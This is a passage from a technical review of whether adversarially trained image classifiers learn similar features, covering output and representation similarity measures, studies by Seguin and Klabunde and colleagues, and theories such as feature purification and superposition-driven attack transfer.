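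The remedy is to subtract from each picture's logits their average over the classes. This differs from the mean-centring of representations, which subtracts each neuron's average over the pictures. Centring the logits does not change the prediction, because softmax probabilities depend only on the centred logits (*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, 2026). *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead removes the shift by subtracting the logit of one reference class before measuring the distance between two models. With a cosine, the result would depend on the choice of reference class. For the logits (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), centring gives a cosine of −0.5, while subtracting the third class's logit gives 0 and subtracting the first's gives −0.71.

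A cosine between centred logits still ignores confidence. The vectors (2, 0, −2) and (20, 0, −20) have a cosine of 1, although the first puts 0.87 on the top class and the second puts practically everything there. Comparing the probabilities avoids both problems. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability vectors $p$ and $q$ with their average $m=(p+q)/2$:

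$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

It is 0 when the two vectors are identical and 1 when no class has nonzero probability in both. For the two networks in the first example, it is 0.77 with or without the added 10.

### How much two accurate networks must agree

The simplest comparison of outputs is agreement, the share of pictures to which two networks assign the same class. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, then

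$$\max(a+b-1,\;0)\;\le\;\text{agreement}\;\le\;1-|a-b| .$$

Two networks with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if one recognizes cats by their ears and the other by their tails. This agreement comes from matching the same labels, so it isn't evidence of shared features.

The cosine between centred logits has the same weakness. Suppose two networks classify inputs into ten classes, the correct class scores 10 points above the others on average, and every logit in each network carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two sets of logits share only the correct class's lead, yet their centred cosine is about 0.91. If that lead is only 3 points and the noise stays the same, the cosine falls to about 0.47. A network with less confident outputs can therefore score lower even if its features are just as similar to the other network's.

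Klabunde and colleagues describe several corrections in their survey of similarity measures. One divides the share of inputs on which two networks disagree by a network's error rate. Another measures where the observed disagreement falls between the smallest and largest values that the two error rates allow. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected if the two networks' predictions were independent. This corrects for how often each class is predicted, but not for accuracy. With 1,000 equally common classes, the expected agreement is 0.1%, so kappa would hardly differ from raw agreement.

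The survey also describes ModelDiff, which compares two networks by how much an attack changes their outputs. For each picture, it computes the cosine between a network's output before and after the attack. It then takes the cosine between the two networks' lists of these values. This would be a poor test of whether robust networks converge, because an attack barely changes the outputs of very robust networks. Nearly every entry in both lists would be close to 1, and so would the final cosine, whatever features the networks used.

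Comparing outputs is more informative where the labels don't force networks to agree, such as on difficult pictures or in the ranking of the wrong classes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that standard ResNets trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet disagreed substantially between runs, especially on pictures they misclassified.

### Robust networks that differ only in their seed

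Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, examined these freer parts of the output. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using three random seeds for standard training and three for adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The standard networks classified 94.5% of ordinary test images correctly and none under attack. The robust networks, taken from epoch 40, classified 74.0% of ordinary images correctly and 41.5% under attack.

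For each class, the first test ranked the test pictures by each network's confidence. It then counted the pictures whose ranks in two networks differed by more than half of the largest possible difference, which is about 500 places with 1,000 test pictures per class. Only about 1.1% of pictures differed this much between two robust networks, compared with 11.8% between a robust and a standard network.

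Two random rankings would give 25%, because two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by more than 0.5 in 25% of cases. On this measure, a robust and a standard network are therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and chance, while two robust networks are close to perfect consistency. The robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, and the standard networks were confident about a more varied set of pictures.

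These two figures establish that the training method affects confidence. Whether robust networks are more alike than standard ones depends on how pairs of standard networks compare. Seguin and colleagues' second measure, the average overlap of class rankings, bears on this more directly. Each network orders the ten classes by their logits for a picture, and the average overlap at depth $k$ is

$$\mathrm{AO}@k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{i},$$

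where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the top $i$ classes in the two networks. If one network ranks "cat, dog, frog" and the other "cat, frog, dog", the overlaps are 1, 1/2 and 1, and AO@3 is 0.83. Random orderings of ten classes would give 0.2 at that depth. Adding a constant to all the logits does not affect the order, so the measure avoids the problem with the plain cosine.

On CIFAR-10, the class rankings of robust networks from different seeds overlapped significantly more with one another than with those of standard networks. This could have been because robust networks share a typical ranking for each class. If every robust network ranked "dog" second for every cat and "truck" second for every car, their rankings would match without reflecting anything specific to the particular picture.

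Seguin and colleagues tested whether this overlap depends only on a picture's class. They shuffled the pictures within each class and compared, for example, one network's ranking for a cat with another network's ranking for a different cat. The overlap between robust networks then dropped below the overlap between standard ones. The robust networks' agreement on the same picture therefore reflects details of that picture and not only its class.

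Accuracy explains some of the drop in overlap after shuffling. Two standard networks each rank the right class first about 94% of the time, so they usually share a top class even when given pictures of different cats. Robust networks with 74% accuracy share one much less often. But lower accuracy alone would not make two robust networks produce similar rankings for the same picture, so the high overlap before shuffling still needs an explanation, and common features are a plausible one.

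The result held only partly on CIFAR-100. Standard networks overlapped more with one another than robust networks did when $k$ was below 10, and robust networks overlapped more only at larger $k$. Accuracy was also lower on this dataset, at 76.1% for standard networks and 49.1% for robust ones. Shuffling again reduced overlap more for the robust networks, so their rankings were still more specific to each picture. But at the top of the ranking, the claim that robust networks give more similar outputs than standard ones holds only on the other dataset, not on CIFAR-100.

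### What the order of the wrong classes contains

Seguin and colleagues found that the differences in class order matter for robustness. They used distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher's outputs. Students trained on ordinary pictures to reproduce a robust teacher's logits classified 30.4% of test pictures correctly under attack, although their training included no adversarial pictures.

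Seguin and colleagues then kept the teacher's three highest logits for each picture and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. The students retained almost 80% of the full robustness. Seven of the ten logits had to be kept for students to come within 1% of full robustness. In another test, they kept the robust teacher's logit values but assigned them to classes in a standard teacher's order. Students trained on this mixture had 87.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack.

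The teacher's mistakes also helped the students resist attacks. Students that learned only its highest logit, with the others shuffled, still scored 13.3% under attack. The teacher had misclassified 19.6% of the training pictures, and when Seguin and colleagues corrected those answers, the score fell to 0.1%. A robust network's errors evidently contain information about which pictures it treats as similar.

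A comparison within single networks suggests what that information might be. Seguin and colleagues chose a picture and looked for others whose logits had the highest cosine similarity to its own. In a robust network, the closest pictures had similar colours and shapes but sometimes belonged to a different class. In a standard network, they mostly belonged to the same class but looked quite different. Two robust networks could therefore rank the classes alike because both respond to visible colour and shape. They would then share features, though perhaps very general ones.

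### Different architectures on three datasets

The modified universality hypothesis covers different architectures as well as random seeds. The ImageNet experiments behind it mostly compared representations. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (ICLR workshop, 2025), Klabunde and colleagues retested the hypothesis with more measures, two more datasets and a direct comparison of predictions.

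Klabunde and colleagues used seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two Wide ResNets, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They took some of the networks from a collection that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 and trained the rest with the same settings. They also used seven architectures on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. The L2 robustness levels $\varepsilon$ were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except on CIFAR-10, where the highest was 1 because the images are smaller. They always compared two networks with the same $\varepsilon$ and the same training data.

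Each pair of networks received ordinary pictures and inverted images, which combine a picture of one class with the features that a chosen network uses to recognize another class. Because each inverted image is based on one network's features, every pair had two tests, one with each network's images.

Four measures compared the penultimate layers. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity depend on the overall arrangement of the pictures. Representation topology divergence compares the shapes of the two clouds of points, for example in how their parts connect. The fourth, Jaccard similarity, is more local. It finds the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in both networks and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct ones:

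$$\mathrm{Jaccard}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_i^A\cap N_i^B|}{|N_i^A\cup N_i^B|}.$$

If two networks share five of ten neighbours for every picture, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

These measures use different scales. Klabunde and colleagues scale each representation to a total length of 1 and report Procrustes similarity as $(2-d)/2$, where $d$ is the Procrustes distance. Since $d$ cannot exceed $\sqrt2$ for matrices of that length, the score is always at least 0.29. A Procrustes score of 0.5 therefore indicates less similarity than it appears to, while a Jaccard score of 0.5 would be very high. It makes more sense to compare each measure's scores across robustness levels than to compare scores between measures.

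### Predictions on ordinary and inverted images

On ordinary images, average agreement fell as $\varepsilon$ rose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence did not show convergence either, since its values varied more across pairs at higher robustness levels. Agreement stayed well below the maximum that the networks' accuracies allow, which it should have approached if training one robust network were enough to know how all the others behave.

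The trend reversed on inverted images, where agreement and the similarity of predicted probabilities both rose with robustness on ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10. Clear differences remained even at the highest levels. Klabunde and colleagues infer that robustness makes the features networks use more similar, but not universal.

Some of this rise may come from visible content in the images, as with the earlier scores on inverted images. Images inverted from more robust networks show more of the target, so agreement could rise with $\varepsilon$ even if the second network were always the same standard one.

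### Representations on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues then checked whether the disagreements came from the representations. On ImageNet-1k, they largely confirmed the earlier finding that representations of ordinary pictures grow more alike as $\varepsilon$ rises. The four measures generally showed the same trend, so it is not specific to CKA. Some of them gave lower similarity than Jones and colleagues had reported.

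The trend did not hold consistently on the other two datasets. Of the four measures, only Jaccard similarity had a significant rank correlation with robustness on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10. Absolute similarity scores were high on ImageNet-100 and lower on CIFAR-10. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

The lack of a trend on ImageNet-100 is limited evidence against the hypothesis, because four architectures give only six pairs at each robustness level. Also, if the standard networks were already very similar, robustness could not have increased their similarity much.

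The low similarity on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Insufficient robustness is unlikely to be the reason, because an L2 change of 1 is large for such small images. The result also fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that two robust ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 had a slightly lower CKA on ordinary images than two standard ones. However, several of the standard CIFAR-10 networks had low accuracy for their size. ResNeXt-50 reached 81.5% and the two Wide ResNets about 83%, compared with 93.2% for the much smaller ResNet-18. The low similarity could therefore partly reflect architectures or training settings that did not suit small images.

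### Similar representations with different answers

On ImageNet-1k, the representations became more alike while the predictions agreed less. Klabunde and colleagues used the networks trained at $\varepsilon=3$ to test whether the average similarity hid a lower similarity for pictures on which the networks disagreed. According to the three global measures, representations were more similar for those pictures. Jaccard similarity was lower for them, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

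The sizes of the two groups may have influenced the global measures. If 3,000 of 10,000 pictures are in the smaller group, two unrelated layers of 512 neurons would have a Procrustes cosine of about 0.35 on that group, compared with 0.19 on the full set. This could make networks look more similar on the smaller group than they are, but it would not produce the large difference in the other direction that the explanation requires.

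Klabunde and colleagues then tested the role of the last layer. They removed it from the $\varepsilon=3$ networks and trained a new linear classifier on each network's fixed representations for 30 epochs, using the ordinary ImageNet training images. The new classifiers were less accurate than the old ones and lost some robustness. Lower accuracy usually reduces agreement, because networks can make different mistakes. Yet the new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either robust or standard networks did, except in pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

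Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the divergence arises in the classifier. They suggest that a network's early layers settle before its late ones, as Raghu and colleagues had found in 2017. The last layer would then receive stable input only towards the end of training and have too little time left to reach the same solution in every network. On this account, robust networks are partly universal, since they represent images in a shared way but differ in how they classify those representations.

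The retraining experiment is good evidence that robust representations share enough information to support more consistent answers, but it does not establish that the networks differ only in their classifiers. Suppose two networks share one strong feature with a variance of 9, and each also has a weak feature of its own with a variance of 1. The CKA between them is $81/82$, or 0.99. If the original classifiers use both features, the networks will disagree on some inputs where the weak features decide the prediction. If new classifiers rely mainly on the strong feature, agreement will rise and accuracy will fall. Klabunde and colleagues observed the same pattern, but in this example the original disagreement comes from differences between the representations.

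This alternative is plausible because CKA gives little weight to weak directions, and Ding and colleagues showed that such directions can hold most of the information a classifier needs. One could test it by training the new classifiers until they match the accuracy of the originals, then checking whether they still agree more than the originals do. A second test would be to retrain the classifiers of standard networks. If their agreement rose just as much, the gain would come from giving every network the same simple final training, and it would be little evidence about robust features.

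### Lower accuracy and irregular networks

Robust networks are less accurate than standard ones, which makes the fall in agreement harder to interpret. On ImageNet-1k, the average accuracy of the seven networks drops from 75.6% at $\varepsilon=0$ to 63.0% at $\varepsilon=3$. The gap between the best and the worst network grows from about 8 percentage points to about 17.

The accuracies of ResNet-18 and the larger Wide ResNet limit how much the two networks can agree. After standard training, their accuracies are 69.8% and 77.9%, so their agreement must lie between 48% and 92%. At $\varepsilon=3$, their accuracies are 53.1% and 69.7%, so the range is 23% to 83%. If agreement fell from 70% to 60%, it would still rise relative to the possible range, from 50% of the way between the minimum and maximum to 61%.

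Klabunde and colleagues address this objection by showing that the observed agreement was not close to its upper limit, so the robust networks could have agreed more than they did. They acknowledge that agreement rose with robustness relative to the possible range, but they give this less weight because the lower limit is unrealistic. Two networks would reach it only if their mistakes overlapped on as few images as possible and they gave different wrong answers wherever both failed.

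Their reply is enough to reject the strict claim that robust networks make the same predictions. But the fall in agreement does not show that robust networks have less in common than standard ones. If the two networks above made their errors independently, they would agree on about 54% of pictures after standard training and 37% at $\varepsilon=3$. Agreement could therefore fall by up to 17 points with robust networks still at least as far above this baseline as standard ones.

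Some of the networks also have accuracies that do not fit their robustness levels. Accuracy on ordinary images normally falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, as it does for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k. A dash in the table marks a level with no value.

| Network and dataset | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 75.8% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet-1k | 77.4% | – | – | 60.1% | 66.1% |
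| ResNeXt-50, ImageNet-1k | 77.3% | – | 59.7% | 72.5% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 90.3% | 86.1% | – |

DenseNet-161 was less accurate at $\varepsilon=1$ than at $\varepsilon=3$, and its accuracy under attack was 13.3% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 62.7% at $\varepsilon=3$. Its training at $\varepsilon=1$ probably went wrong or stopped too early. The same may be true of ResNeXt-50 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Each of the seven networks belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one bad network can noticeably lower the average agreement.

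The ResNet-18 figures look more like a mix-up. Reordered as 90.3%, 86.1% and 81.9%, they would be close to the DenseNet-161 figures on the same dataset (91.9%, 88.3% and 83.6%). The accuracies under attack fit that order too. The similarity scores are unaffected if only the published figures are out of order, but if the networks themselves are mislabeled, some CIFAR-10 comparisons combined networks of different robustness.

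These irregularities make the ImageNet-1k trend unreliable at intermediate values of $\varepsilon$, and the changing set of architectures from level to level makes it more so. Neither problem affects the two ends of the trend, $\varepsilon=0$ and $\varepsilon=3$, where all seven architectures are present and their accuracies on ordinary images look normal.

### Why the two studies differ

Seguin and colleagues found that robust networks were very consistent with one another, while Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks' predictions did not converge. These results are compatible because the studies varied different things and measured different parts of the output.

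| | Seguin and colleagues | Klabunde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between networks | random seed only | architecture |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-100, CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, up to 3 (up to 1 on CIFAR-10) |
| Comparison of outputs | order of pictures by confidence, order of classes | top class, class probabilities |
| Robust pairs on ordinary pictures | very similar confidence rankings; more overlap in class order than robust–standard pairs on CIFAR-10 | lower agreement than standard pairs |

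Networks that differ only in their seed have the same capacity and nearly the same accuracy. Different architectures differ in both, and adversarial training widens the gaps. Similarity across seeds is therefore a much weaker form of universality than similarity across architectures, since each architecture could still learn its own set of robust features.

The result also depends on the measure. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and "dog" 0.39, while another reverses the two, and both order the other eight classes identically. The networks disagree on the top class, so the image scores 0 on top-class agreement. But the average overlap of their rankings over all ten classes is 0.9, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is almost 0.

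Such near-ties should be more common in robust networks. Seguin and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest logits was much smaller in robust networks than in standard ones, and often close to zero. Smaller gaps could lower agreement even if the features did not change. For example, two networks might have the same gap between the top two classes, except for independent noise in each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shared gap is 5, they almost always choose the same class. If it is 0.5, the noise reverses each network's choice 16% of the time, and they agree on only 73% of pictures.

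At $k=1$, the average overlap is the agreement rate, so the two studies can be compared directly there. On CIFAR-100, standard networks trained from different seeds agreed on the top class more often than robust ones did, and Klabunde and colleagues found a difference in the same direction across architectures. Robust networks had more in common further down the ranking, which the agreement rate does not measure. Measuring the full class order across different architectures, with a shuffle within each class, would show whether the similarity that Seguin and colleagues found extends beyond a single architecture.

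## Why robust networks may look more alike

Robust networks score higher on similarity than standard ones in several comparisons. The increase is consistent only on rebuilt pictures, since Klabunde and colleagues found no steady increase on ordinary ones. Robust networks may score higher because they have learned the same features, because they ignore the same disturbances, or because correlations in the training pictures lead separate networks to arrange their features alike. Researchers could run experiments to distinguish these explanations.

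### Discarding brittle features

Robust networks may share features because fewer are available to them. For this explanation to hold, adversarial training must discard brittle features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether it does in a small network with known features.

The network compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Elimadi made 30 features robust by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity (the share of inputs in which a feature is inactive).

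The design makes this result almost unavoidable. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 with these settings, while a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features than standard training.

Discarding brittle features makes networks more alike only if standard networks learn different selections of them. At the two highest sparsity levels, the standard networks dropped no features, so two of them would share all 100, just as two robust networks would share all 30 of theirs. Elimadi did not compare networks with one another, so the experiment does not establish whether robust networks are more alike.

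Image classifiers also seem to lose brittle features during adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) tracked this process on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Standard training mostly produced non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed them and strengthened robust ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that adversarial training controls superposition in both toy models and ResNet-18, and Elimadi describes the effect as a reduction in superposition. Two robust networks could still keep different features.

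### Feature purification

In another theory, adversarial training removes a small part of every feature and leaves the rest in place. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that this happens in a simple setting. They assume that each picture is a combination of a few patterns plus noise:

$$x=\mathbf{M}z+\xi, \qquad y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j w_j^\star z_j\Big).$$

The columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ are perpendicular patterns, and $z_j$ is the strength of pattern $j$ in the picture. Each picture contains only about $k$ of the $d$ patterns, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. The label $y$ depends on all the patterns, with weights $w_j^\star$ of similar size. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

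At random initialization, some neurons point slightly more towards one pattern than towards the others. Gradient descent increases this difference until each of these neurons mainly detects its pattern. If the network has somewhat more neurons than there are patterns, at least one neuron learns to detect each pattern. The initialization therefore determines which neuron detects which pattern, but the network learns all the patterns either way.

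Standard training also adds a little of every other pattern to each neuron. A typical neuron for pattern $j$ ends up, apart from its overall scale, as

$$w\approx \mathbf{M}_j+\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\ne j}w_{j'}^\star\,\mathbf{M}_{j'},$$

where $\Theta(k/d)$ means a number of about that size. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture. It builds up because the direction $\sum_j w_j^\star\mathbf{M}_j$ correlates with the label on average, so each training step moves the neurons slightly towards it.

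The dense mixture hardly affects ordinary pictures, which contain few patterns at a time. But a perturbation spread over all $d$ patterns activates it about $\sqrt d$ times as strongly as an ordinary picture of the same length, or 100 times as strongly with 10,000 patterns. Standard training therefore leaves the mixture in place, and the network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary pictures but almost none under attack. The proof shows that this happens even with unlimited training pictures.

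Adversarial training introduces perturbations that activate the mixture, and gradient descent then removes it. In total, the weights change by a vanishing fraction of their size. If training uses the one-step gradient method as its attack, the resulting network withstands nearly every perturbation up to a given L2 length, including those from stronger attacks.

Allen-Zhu and Li's proof starts adversarial training from a network that has already had standard training, partly because separately trained networks are hard to compare. They also measured weights in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and found that most neurons' weight vectors kept roughly the same direction during adversarial training. These measurements track one network over time, so they do not test whether two robust networks become similar.

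Allen-Zhu and Li's theory predicts that robust networks share features, because each one learns every pattern. But it predicts that standard networks share features too, including the dense mixture that makes them brittle. This mixture depends on the data and labels rather than the random initialization, and Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

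This fits the high CKA that Nanda and colleagues measured between standard networks on ordinary pictures, but not the much lower STIR scores of the same networks on rebuilt pictures. If both networks had the same dense mixture, a picture altered to match a target in one network should nearly match it in the other. Real standard networks probably have brittle features that differ between networks, alongside any they share. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that natural images have much richer structure than their model, and that the mixtures in real networks may have more structure too.

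### What robust representations retain

Even if robust networks keep the same features, those features could be specific patterns, such as cat ears, or general properties, such as colour and outline. Engstrom and colleagues studied what the representations encode in standard and robust ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet.

In one experiment, researchers altered a source picture to match a target's representation while limiting how much the picture could change. A small change was enough for the standard network, but for the robust network the match stayed poor until the change was much larger than the perturbations used in training. Training against small perturbations had therefore also affected how the network represents pictures that differ by much more.

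The robust network also retained the content of images unlike its training data. Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed images of classes missing from the training set, and even structured random patterns, and the results consistently resembled the targets. They infer that robust representations capture general features, not only those needed for classification.

They then changed pictures to make a single coordinate of $R(x)$ as large as possible. In the robust network, this produced recognizable patterns, and the pattern for a given coordinate was the same from different starting pictures. It also appeared in the test pictures that activated the coordinate most. In the standard network, the altered pictures usually looked meaningless or much like the starting picture.

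These results make shared features more plausible, because patterns visible in many kinds of pictures are available to any network. However, each test used one network at a time, and another robust network could respond to different recognizable patterns. The ability to rebuild pictures also fits the weaker explanation that visible content raises the similarity scores.

### Ignoring the same disturbances

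Two networks that are unaffected by exactly the same input changes must retain the same information. In a linear network, for instance, the input directions that have no effect on the output determine the directions the network uses. Adversarial training imposes a much weaker condition, that a network's prediction stay the same when the change is small, and networks with different features can meet it equally well.

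Such a limited common invariance could still produce a large gap in similarity. Suppose that every network has nine directions that separate the ten classes, and that standard networks also have 18 directions that respond only to faint noise. On ordinary photographs, the noise directions barely vary, so all networks look alike. On rebuilt pictures, leftover noise could make each of them vary as much as a class direction. The CKA between a standard network's representations of the original and rebuilt pictures would then be

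$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9}\,\sqrt{9+18}}=\sqrt{\frac{9}{27}}\approx0.58,$$

while a robust network without noise directions would score 1. The choice of 18 is arbitrary, but the result resembles the pattern that Nanda and colleagues found with STIR. Robust networks in this example share no more features than standard ones do. They only respond less to noise.

Invariance to small disturbances probably doesn't fully explain the similarity, though. STIR was far lower between ResNet-18s trained with different adversarial methods than between two trained with the same method, even though all the methods gave similar robustness. Something more specific than this invariance must have made networks trained with the same method so similar.

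*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the representations of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with those of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step and does not need to classify them. The more robust classifiers tended to resemble the diffusion model more closely. This suggests that some of the similarity between robust networks comes from general image structure that networks also learn through other kinds of training.

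The trend has other possible causes. The better robust classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary pictures, which the paper offers as an explanation. Many had also trained on large numbers of synthetic images, so they may have learned regularities that a diffusion model introduced.

Heavy data augmentation also makes networks less sensitive to changes in their inputs. Zhang and colleagues' results on augmentation and Cianfarani and colleagues' results on Gabor noise do not suggest that it makes networks more similar to standard ones. But two augmented networks could still resemble each other. If they did so as closely as two robust networks do, the similarity would not be specific to adversarial training.

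Training on simplified pictures would allow a similar test. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) used low-rank versions of ImageNet pictures, which keep only the strongest components of each image. The rank-100 versions look identical to the originals, but a ResNet-50 trained on them was 4.3% less accurate on full pictures, so the originals must contain useful patterns that people cannot see. Training at lower ranks made networks more robust on ImageNet, though less than adversarial training did, and did not help on CIFAR-10. Two networks trained on the same low-rank pictures could not learn the missing patterns, so comparing them would show how much similarity comes from removing faint detail alone.

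### How many dimensions robust networks use

Networks have less room to differ when their representations vary in fewer directions. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) summarize earlier work in which adversarial training reduced the rank of weights and representations, and forcing either to have low rank could make networks more robust. They also found that adversarial images raised the dimension of early layers more than ordinary image corruptions did. This agrees with the idea that attacks activate directions that are mostly inactive on natural images.

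The most extreme figures come from *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020), which trained ResNet-18s to produce representations that stay the same under attack. They had 6 principal components on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 76 on CIFAR-100, fewer than with standard training, ordinary adversarial training or TRADES.

Placing ten classes at equal distances from one another requires nine dimensions. A representation reduced this far may contain little beyond the predicted class, which is enough to give two networks a high CKA. Ordinary robust networks use more dimensions, so they have not necessarily collapsed this far. Still, a smaller number of dimensions could account for some of their similarity.

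Robust networks can use many of their available dimensions or very few. *Parseval Networks* (2017) describes a method that improves robustness by limiting how much each layer can amplify changes. Networks trained this way used about 81% of the available dimensions in the third layer and 56% in the fourth. Another training method in the same experiment also improved robustness, but its networks used only 0.4% in each of these layers. Comparing pairs of networks from each group would show whether similarity depends on robustness or on the number of dimensions used.

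Reducing the dimension can even create weaknesses. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. As the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, attacks increasingly exploited interference between the directions for different classes.

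*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that adversarial training lowers "effective dimensionality", which falls almost linearly as robustness rises. The paper uses the term for the complexity of the whole model, not for the number of directions its representations use.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network reached that confidence. For a standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, whereas real pictures of one class varied along about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had sets of lower dimension.

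A robust network thus accepts a narrower range of inputs as cats, even though small changes to an input affect it less. The 90% threshold may exaggerate this difference, because on CIFAR-10 pictures that they classify correctly, standard networks are often at least 95% confident, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. The dimension also does not show whether two networks accept the same inputs, since two narrow sets may overlap little.

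### Arrangements that the data determine

Two networks can have the same features but place them at different angles to one another. If the data determine these angles, independently trained networks will look alike after a rotation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that superposition might explain why adversarial examples exist and transfer, but left open how large a part it plays in practice. Stevinson and colleagues later worked out how correlations in the data could produce the transfer.

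Their toy network receives several numbers for each class and has to identify the class with the largest total. It compresses these inputs linearly into fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the classes' directions interfere. Let $v_i$ be the direction for class $i$. The most effective attack for turning class $s$ into class $t$ changes the inputs for class $i$ in proportion to

$$\delta_i\propto v_i^\top(v_t-v_s).$$

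Attacks found by projected gradient descent agreed closely with this formula, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

For example, suppose a network places classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 at right, up, left and down in a plane. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the four inputs by (−1, 1, 1, −1), so it also changes the inputs for classes 3 and 4. The attack raises class 2's lead over class 1 by 4. In a second network that swaps the positions of classes 3 and 4, the same attack doesn't change that lead, because the four input changes contribute 1, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero.

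Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference. If a second network has directions $v_i'=Qv_i$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, then

$$(v_i')^\top(v_t'-v_s')=v_i^\top Q^\top Q(v_t-v_s)=v_i^\top(v_t-v_s).$$

The two networks therefore have the same best attacks. Linear CKA and Procrustes alignment would also treat their representations as identical.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether data can determine the arrangement by training networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated data, each input was active independently of the others. In the paired data, each input for one class tended to be active together with an input for a partner class. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to be active together. The researchers compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

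| Correlation | Arrangement in separate networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | varied widely | 5% |
| Paired | partly the same | 33% |
| Global | nearly the same up to rotation | 98% |

The transfer rates had standard deviations of 5, 18 and 11 percentage points across pairs, but the differences between the averages are far too large to be due to chance. All the networks solved the same kind of task, so the change comes from the correlations in the data.

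An independent replication in 2026 also found that more strongly correlated inputs led to more similar arrangements and more transfer, although the rates for paired and global correlation differed from the original ones, as did some of the settings. Stevinson and colleagues had proposed that features that are often active together become perpendicular, which would reduce interference. In the replication, this happened when the network had enough dimensions, but when dimensions were scarce, the features moved towards a single shared direction.

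Real images seem to constrain the arrangement too. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the classifier. For each network, they computed the cosine between every pair of class directions, then correlated these cosines across seeds. The correlation was 0.99 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions.

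All of these networks had standard training, so the data can make standard networks alike, but this alone does not explain why robust networks would be more alike. For the data to explain the difference, adversarial training would have to leave features whose arrangement depends more strongly on the data. This is plausible because large visible features such as wheels and headlights often occur together, while faint textures may vary more independently. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on feature geometry to future work. A simple first test would be to measure whether robust features correlate with one another more strongly in natural images than non-robust features do.

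### Controls that separate the explanations

Several controls could distinguish shared features from the other explanations.

| Control | Expected if robust networks share specific features | Expected if something else raises the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a robust network with an untrained one | low similarity | high similarity, because the pictures themselves produce it |
| Train robust networks on unrelated tasks | similarity falls | similarity stays high, because both ignore the same disturbances |
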